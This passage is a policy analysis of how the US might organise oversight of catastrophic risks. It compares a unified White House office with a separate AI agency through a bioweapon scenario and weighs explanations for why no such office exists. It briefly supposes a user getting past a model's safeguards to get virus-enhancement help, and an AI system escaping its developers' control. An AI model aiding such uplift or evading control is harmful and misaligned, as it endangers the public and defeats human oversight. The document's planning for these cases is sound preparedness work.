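Biology is the best test of the two designs because preparing for biological threats takes both AI expertise and ordinary disaster planning. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses and calls for several layers of defense before the technology becomes more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the current system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain threats.

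In a hypothetical scenario, an AI company notices that a user has bypassed its model's safeguards and received help with making a virus more dangerous. The company closes the account and tells the government. Two weeks later, a firm that makes synthetic DNA receives a suspicious order. A month after that, hospitals in one city begin to see patients with an unusual disease.

In the first design, one White House office covers all catastrophic risks and has an AI division. In the second, an AI agency in the Commerce or Energy Department tests models and can order companies to act, while a small White House office coordinates work on all catastrophic risks, including AI.

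| Stage | One office | AI agency and White House coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Company sends an alert | AI division judges how serious it is | AI agency does the same, then must tell the coordinator |
| DNA firm reports an order | Biological staff can compare it with the alert in the same building | Someone has to match records held by two organizations |
| Model needs fixing or withdrawing | Director needs regulatory powers, or must persuade the company | AI agency uses its legal powers |
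| Investigators look for the user | FBI leads | FBI leads |
| Disease spreads | Health agencies and FEMA respond, with the office coordinating | The same, with the AI agency supplying what the model revealed |
| Congress wants an explanation | One director answers | Two leaders answer, and may blame each other |

The second stage matters most. Suppose companies send 1,000 serious alerts a year, and only one of the users is really planning an attack. Half of real attackers place a suspicious DNA order that a firm reports, and so does 1 in 1,000 of the other users, perhaps for legitimate research. On the alert alone, the chance that a given user is an attacker is 0.1 percent. If the same user also has a suspicious order, the chance becomes:

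(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ [(0.001 × 0.5) + (0.999 × 0.001)] ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

Investigators would get one or two such matches a year instead of 1,000 names. The two pieces of information together justify an urgent investigation, though neither justifies much action alone. The matching would still miss half of the real attackers, so the government could not ignore everyone else. The matching would also need legal limits, since most people in the records would have done nothing wrong.

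The single office has an advantage here because the two teams would work for the same director. But they might still not share information, especially if the alert is a trade secret and the biological intelligence is classified. The two-body design could work nearly as well if the law required the AI agency to pass on serious alerts within, say, 24 hours and named the official who had to compare them with biological reports. Without that law, the AI agency might not pass on the alert until patients reached the hospital.

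At the third stage, the AI agency does better because its staff would already know the company's engineers, have tested earlier versions of the model and have a procedure for ordering changes. A White House director would either lack those powers or have to use them personally, and the president's political interests could influence those decisions. Neither design would help much if the company had published the model for anyone to download, because no official could recall the copies.

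Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Triggers would help under either design. For example, a confirmed failure of a model's biological safeguards could require a meeting within a day, and a match with a DNA order could require the FBI and the health department to join. Officials would spend less time arguing about whether the evidence was strong enough to call anyone. A trigger that went off too often would soon lose its effect, so the agencies would have to revise it as they learned how many alerts were false.

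By the fifth stage, the origin of the disease matters less. Doctors need tests, protective equipment and treatments whether the germ came from a farm, a laboratory accident or an attacker who used a chatbot. The chatbot's records could save time if they showed what the attacker had tried to make, and might help identify the person. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organizes its plan for biological threats around prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. (Sherwood-Randall took over the White House's WMD post in 2013.) AI models are a central subject of the chapter on prevention, alongside biological data, specialized design tools, DNA orders and laboratories. Much of the rest of such a plan would be needed even if AI did not exist.

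### Which functions the two could share

The scenario supports dividing AI work by function rather than merging it completely into the office or keeping it completely separate. A permanent catastrophic risk body could do six jobs, and AI fits well into most of them as long as another organization handles testing and regulation.

| Function | Shared or separate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Shared, using the AI agency's estimates | AI changes the likelihood of other catastrophes |
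| Warning to the president | Shared | One official can combine AI alerts with other intelligence |
| Coordination | Shared | The same agencies respond to many kinds of emergency |
| Budget review | Shared, with separate totals for each hazard | Some measures are substitutes for each other |
| Planning and exercises | Mostly shared | Effects on the public are similar, except in a loss of control |
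| Reports to Congress | Shared, with a separate AI chapter | Congress needs to compare the risks |
| Testing models | Separate | Needs specialist staff and secure computers |
| Receiving companies' incident reports | Separate, with a duty to pass on serious ones | Needs technical judgment and protection for trade secrets |
| Setting rules and blocking releases | Separate | Needs legal procedures and distance from the president's staff |

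The hardest case is an AI system that its developers can no longer control. The AI agency would understand the system best, but it might need the Pentagon, foreign governments and data center owners to act within hours. Only the White House could bring them together that quickly. The agency and the White House would need to write and practice a response plan together, and decide beforehand who could order a data center to shut down.

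This division would need legal protections. Congress could reserve a minimum share of the coordinator's staff for hazards other than AI and require the office to report on each of those hazards every year. It could also require the AI agency to answer the coordinator's questions by a fixed date, so that the national assessment did not depend on the agency's voluntary cooperation. If Congress did not want to create a new coordinator, it could add AI to the examples in the 2022 Act and require DHS to use the results of the government's own model tests.

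The task force's report could affect these choices sooner than any bill. Clayton could recommend making his group permanent, handing the work to the Commerce Department's center, or letting the industry regulate itself. A permanent task force for AI alone would have senior members and access to intelligence, but it would leave biological planning to a pandemic office and an NSC team, both with very few staff. It would also leave DHS to compare AI with other catastrophes, which the law requires it to do, though it has no say over the companies that build the models.

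## Why no permanent office has been created

The US government often creates offices for single dangers. It has a drug office, a cyber director and a pandemic office, and since October 2026 it has had a task force on AI. Any explanation of why it has no general office for catastrophic risk also has to account for these. For example, most of these offices would not exist if politicians simply ignored the future.

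Congress came closest to creating a permanent office in 2022, but negotiators dropped an interagency committee from the catastrophic risk bill without giving a public reason. The evidence about motives is therefore mostly indirect.

### Whether voters reward prevention

One common explanation is voter behavior. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that Americans reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They compared results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in nearly every US county, with records of federal disaster spending and disaster damage. They measured changes within each county so that one that always voted Republican or often flooded would not distort the result, and they also adjusted for national swings.

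From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person added almost 0.8 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Only payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, while grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris did not. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief.

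The widely repeated claim that each dollar of preparedness saves $15 comes from the same study. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 per dollar spent. Adding later cycles raises the total to about $15, assuming effectiveness falls by 6 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent. The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for past projects, and the next project might be less useful. But it counts only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit.

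Later research disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Prevention stayed ahead after respondents read arguments for both sides, and respondents rewarded hypothetical governors more for prevention than for relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

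Both studies could be right. Voters may want prevention but rarely learn which politician funded it, while relief arrives as a check after a well-publicized disaster. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research finding that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness.

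Evidence from one FEMA program suggests that visible prevention can win votes. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 percentage points better for the Democrats, who then held the White House, in participating counties than in others. They could not rule out that other differences between the two groups of counties explained the gap.

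Voters' behavior is a poor explanation for the lack of a permanent office, though it helps explain why the government spends so much more on relief than on prevention. An office with 20 employees would cost very little, and most voters would never hear of it. Voters also didn't stop Congress from creating cyber and pandemic offices, which work largely on prevention.

### A benefit that no group lobbies for

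Preventing a global catastrophe helps every country, including those that pay nothing toward it. Just Security called such prevention a global public good and added that politicians have little reason to avert a crisis that is unlikely to happen for several elections. Some philosophers defend spending on prevention because an enormous number of people might live in the future, a view known as longtermism. If the case for spending depended on this view, Congress might be neglecting the subject simply because most Americans do not share it.

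Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the government's ordinary cost-benefit rules already justify much more spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and their calculation works like this:

1. A set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new germs, taking land-based missiles off high alert and funding AI safety research.
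2. Together they would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
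5. Discounting by 7 percent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on special concern for future generations or for people in other countries.

The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds that fit what is known about ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. With their cautious figures for everything else, the measures are worth their cost only if they reduce the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points. Someone who expected the government to waste most of the money could reasonably doubt that the reduction would be that large. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, a reduction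 of about 0.025 percentage points would be enough.

Their argument about pandemics is firmer because it relies on a past event. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

If these estimates are broadly right, catastrophic risk is neglected mainly for political reasons, not because of Americans' values. The $646 billion benefit comes to about $1,960 per American, and the cost to about $1,210. Each person would gain a net $750 or so over ten years, as a slightly lower chance of dying that they would never notice. People seldom join a lobby group for a benefit like that, whereas police forces and community groups defended the drug office because they received its grants.

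The cost-benefit argument also supports spending on particular measures more directly than it supports an office. A coordinator would be worth having if it helped the government choose better measures. For example, if an office cost $100 million over the decade and raised the value of the whole program by 0.1 percent, it would return about $650 million. But the office would achieve little if Congress did not fund the program.

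The lack of a lobby plausibly explains why there is no general office, but having a lobby is not always enough. Congress has still not passed the NCARS bill, although business and environmental groups support it.

### Committees and agencies that guard their territory

Research on homeland security shows that congressional committees strongly resist losing authority. The 9/11 Commission wanted one main committee in each chamber to oversee homeland security. The commissioners debated the idea little, according to the Center for Public Integrity, but it was contentious in Congress because other committees would have lost some jurisdiction. Thomas Kean, who co-chaired the commission, later called the proposal "maybe the toughest recommendation," according to a task force report from the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute.

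The division then worsened. By 2011 even the Senate Aging Committee had some authority over DHS, according to Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011). A statement published by House Rules Committee Democrats (2014) complained that cabinet secretaries had given up power so that the department could be created, but committees had refused to do the same.

Divided oversight can even weaken Congress. An article from LSE (2013) points out that a president gives an agency consistent instructions, while many committees are more likely to disagree and send mixed ones. The researchers call this interpretation speculative. They add that an arrangement that helps individual members win reelection may be bad for Congress as an institution. Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* cites a study that found lawmakers could use oversight procedures to slow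 proposals from an agency they strongly disagreed with. With dozens of committees involved, DHS could lose a lot of time.

In a comparable case, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission asked Congress to create a National Cyber Director and new select committees on cybersecurity. Congress created the director within ten months but never created the committees. Members were apparently more reluctant to give up their own authority than to add a new official to the executive branch.

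Committee jurisdiction does little to explain why there is no small advisory office, since such an office would not take jurisdiction from any committee. It explains more about the absence of an office with strong powers, because a coordinator who could certify budgets would interfere with departments and with the committees that fund them.

A broad subject also gives more committees a chance to delay a bill. The House versions of the 2022 catastrophic risk bill and NCARS each went to more than one committee. Either could fail without open opposition, because a chairman can leave a bill off the schedule.

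### Presidents and their staff

Political scientists have long argued that presidents want advisers they can choose, move and dismiss. In his 1985 essay *The Politicized Presidency*, Terry Moe attributed this to the pressure presidents face because the public holds them responsible for the whole government, but they control only part of it. They therefore bring important work into the White House and fill posts with people who will follow their priorities. A permanent office with duties set by Congress is less useful to them than a few trusted assistants.

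In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis studied 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. They found that agencies created by executive action had significantly less protection from presidential control than those created by law.

This preference helps explain why presidents or their staff left the statutory WMD post empty and abolished the emergency planning office, the NSC's cyber coordinator position and its pandemic team.

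Presidents' dislike of permanent offices does much less to explain why there has never been a general office for all catastrophic risks. A president who wanted flexibility could give one NSC official that responsibility without a law and end the job a year later, but no president is publicly known to have done this. The dislike may still have made Congress less willing to create a permanent office, since members could expect the White House to ignore it.

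### Offices created after a crisis

A different explanation is that Congress and presidents react to the most recent disaster. The dates of the main offices mostly support it:

| Office | Created | Earlier event |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Civil Defense Administration | 1950 | First Soviet atomic test in 1949; start of the Korean War in 1950 |
| FEMA | 1979 | No single disaster |
| White House drug office | 1988 | Crack cocaine epidemic of the 1980s |
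| Nonproliferation coordinator | 1996 | Nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| DHS | 2002 law, opened 2003 | September 11 attacks in 2001 |
| WMD coordinator | 2007 | The same attacks and the 9/11 Commission's report |
| NASA's planetary defense office | 2016 | Meteor explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 |
| NSC health security team | 2016 | Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 |
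| National Cyber Director | 2021 | Years of hacking, including the theft of federal personnel records found in 2015 |
| White House pandemic office | 2022 | COVID-19 |

A list like this can overstate the pattern, because crises are common and almost any new office will follow one. The cyber director is a doubtful case because no single attack led to the law. FEMA, which covers many hazards, is a clear exception, since President Carter proposed it nine months before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

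Within a few days in December 2022, Congress created an office for pandemics and passed the 2022 Act, which required only a report on other catastrophic hazards. COVID-19 had shown how badly prepared the country was for a rare disaster, a lesson that applied equally to nuclear war or a supervolcano. But the pandemic had just killed more than a million Americans, which suggests that Congress is more willing to create an office for a hazard after it has caused mass deaths.

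Governments may draw an even narrower lesson from a crisis. Just Security notes that Britain wrote a detailed plan for an influenza pandemic after the swine flu outbreak of 2009–10 but had none for a new coronavirus. People tend to underestimate events they have never experienced and concentrate on avoiding a repeat of recent ones.

Interest also fades after a disaster. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its flood protection work there. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the project was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, according to surveys cited by Healy and Malhotra, 30 percent of the city's residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop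 is too large for that to explain all of it.

Waiting for a disaster before creating an agency is especially bad for dangers that could destroy civilization. A country can create a flood agency after a flood, but an existential catastrophe may leave no government to create an office.

### The case against a general office

Another possible reason no permanent office exists is that it would be a bad idea. Few critics have written about an office for catastrophic risk in particular, but objections to similar bodies together make a serious case against one.

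If the NSC neglects pandemics or nuclear accidents, the president can tell it to pay more attention. A separate office would hold its own meetings, ask the same agencies for information and compete with the NSC for the president's time. The commission that studied WMD terrorism in 2008 worried about this kind of conflict.

A general office could also make responsibility less clear. The health department would still run vaccine programs and the Pentagon would still control nuclear weapons, but both could say that preventing catastrophes was the new director's job. The director would take the blame for a disaster without having had the power to prevent it. Knowing this, a cautious director might warn about every risk, and officials would soon stop listening.

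The subject may be too vague for a permanent office. Preventing a nuclear war requires diplomats and military planners, while preventing an engineered pandemic requires biologists and laboratory inspectors, and the two groups share few methods. Definitions of a global catastrophe also vary widely. Shulman and Thornley use a threshold of 5 billion deaths, 500 times the 10 million considered by RAND's researchers. A director could use the lower figure to claim authority over a large part of government, or the higher one to ignore almost everything. The office's work would also be very hard to judge, because a decade without a catastrophe would be likely whether or not the office did anything useful.

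Supporters can answer the first objection by pointing to the NSC's record. Its staff have always been free to compare these dangers but have rarely done so for long, because current crises take up their time. A small team inside the NSC that did not manage daily events would avoid most of the duplication. It might still be pulled into a war or a hostage crisis, so the president would have to protect its time.

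Coordinators for a single hazard also have responsibility without power, and Congress created those positions anyway. Congress could limit a general office to jobs that no department now does, such as comparing risks and checking whether several agencies' plans rely on the same supplies, and leave departments fully responsible for their own programs.

Congress could make the subject less vague by setting a numerical threshold. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the damage threshold for federal disaster aid. The lack of shared methods is harder to answer and is a good reason to leave prevention programs with specialists, although someone still has to divide money among them. Success is also hard to judge, but auditors can at least check whether agencies held the exercises and bought the supplies they promised.

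The objections are strong against a large office that would take over existing programs, but fairly weak against a small one that would compare risks and follow up on plans. There is little evidence that these objections decided the outcome in Congress, since no negotiator in 2022 is known to have publicly argued that an interagency committee would be vague or redundant.

### The alarm about AI in autumn 2026

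If Congress ignored catastrophic risk only because few people were thinking about it, a sudden rise in concern should have produced proposals for a general office. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, soon called for urgent action.

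The lawmakers' ideas were almost all about AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a select committee on AI, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call later that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

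House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said lawmakers had to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, scheduled a vote on a narrow data center bill but gave no sign of planning broader rules.

The Democrats won both chambers in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction.

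AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's new majority. In a November 19 letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for a plan on their first day. He wanted outside evaluation of AI models and protection against cyber and biological threats, and suggested considering a select committee and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint House-Senate committee (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

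The best available count of opinion in Congress comes from Oz Amram, who runs a website that grades members on their public statements about existential risk from AI. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) gave an A or a B to 42 senators and 120 House members (about 28 percent of the House) in the next Congress because they had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House, so the House figure is less reliable. The grades also reflect only what members have said, and a member who takes AI risk seriously may still oppose a particular bill.

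Even with those limits, the count suggests that Congress is aware of catastrophic risk. Concern about extinction reached a large share of the Senate, but none of these prominent proposals would create an executive office for catastrophic risk as a whole. More attention led members to propose rules and committees for the danger in the news. This fits the history of offices created after a crisis, except that here members reacted to a public warning before any catastrophe had happened.

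Partisan control may partly explain the choice. Democrats will control Congress in 2027 while Trump is president, so they have more to gain from a committee they run than from an office whose director he would choose. Three months is also a short time, and a broader proposal could still appear once the new Congress meets in January.

Solender found that some members privately disliked the idea of a select committee because it might clash with existing committees, although most sources thought the idea had wide support. One senior Democrat on another committee supported it because the new panel could do the work of learning about AI instead of that member's own staff. Members may willingly give up a difficult subject if they have not yet built up a role in it.

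### Which explanations fit best

| Rank | Explanation | Offices that exist | The missing general office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Congress and presidents respond to the last crisis | Good fit, except for FEMA | Good fit, because no single disaster points to all the hazards |
| 2 | No organized group benefits | Helps explain which offices survived | Good fit, though NCARS has supporters and has not passed |
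| 3 | A general office is a bad idea | Good fit with offices for single hazards | Plausible, but no sign that it decided the outcome in 2022 |
| 4 | Presidents prefer flexible staff | Explains vacancies and closures | Weak, because presidents have not appointed an informal coordinator either |
| 5 | Committees and agencies guard their authority | Weak, because Congress created several offices that cross jurisdictions | Explains limited powers better than absence |
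| 6 | Voters reward relief over prevention | Poor fit with the cyber and pandemic offices | Weak, because few voters would notice a small office |

The ranking is based on about a dozen cases, and several causes probably worked together. After a disaster, survivors, reporters and local officials all demand action on the same problem, and for a time they have the effect of a lobby. No nuclear winter or supervolcano eruption has prompted such demands in the modern United States. Without that pressure, a reluctant president or an uninterested committee chairman is enough to stop a bill.

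Chance may also have mattered. The interagency committee survived until the final negotiations in 2022, so it had some chance of passing. Its main sponsor, Rob Portman, retired from the Senate 11 days after President Biden signed the law. Gary Peters, who led the effort with him, did not run again in 2026 and will leave in January 2027. These departures matter because a cause with no lobby depends heavily on a few interested members.
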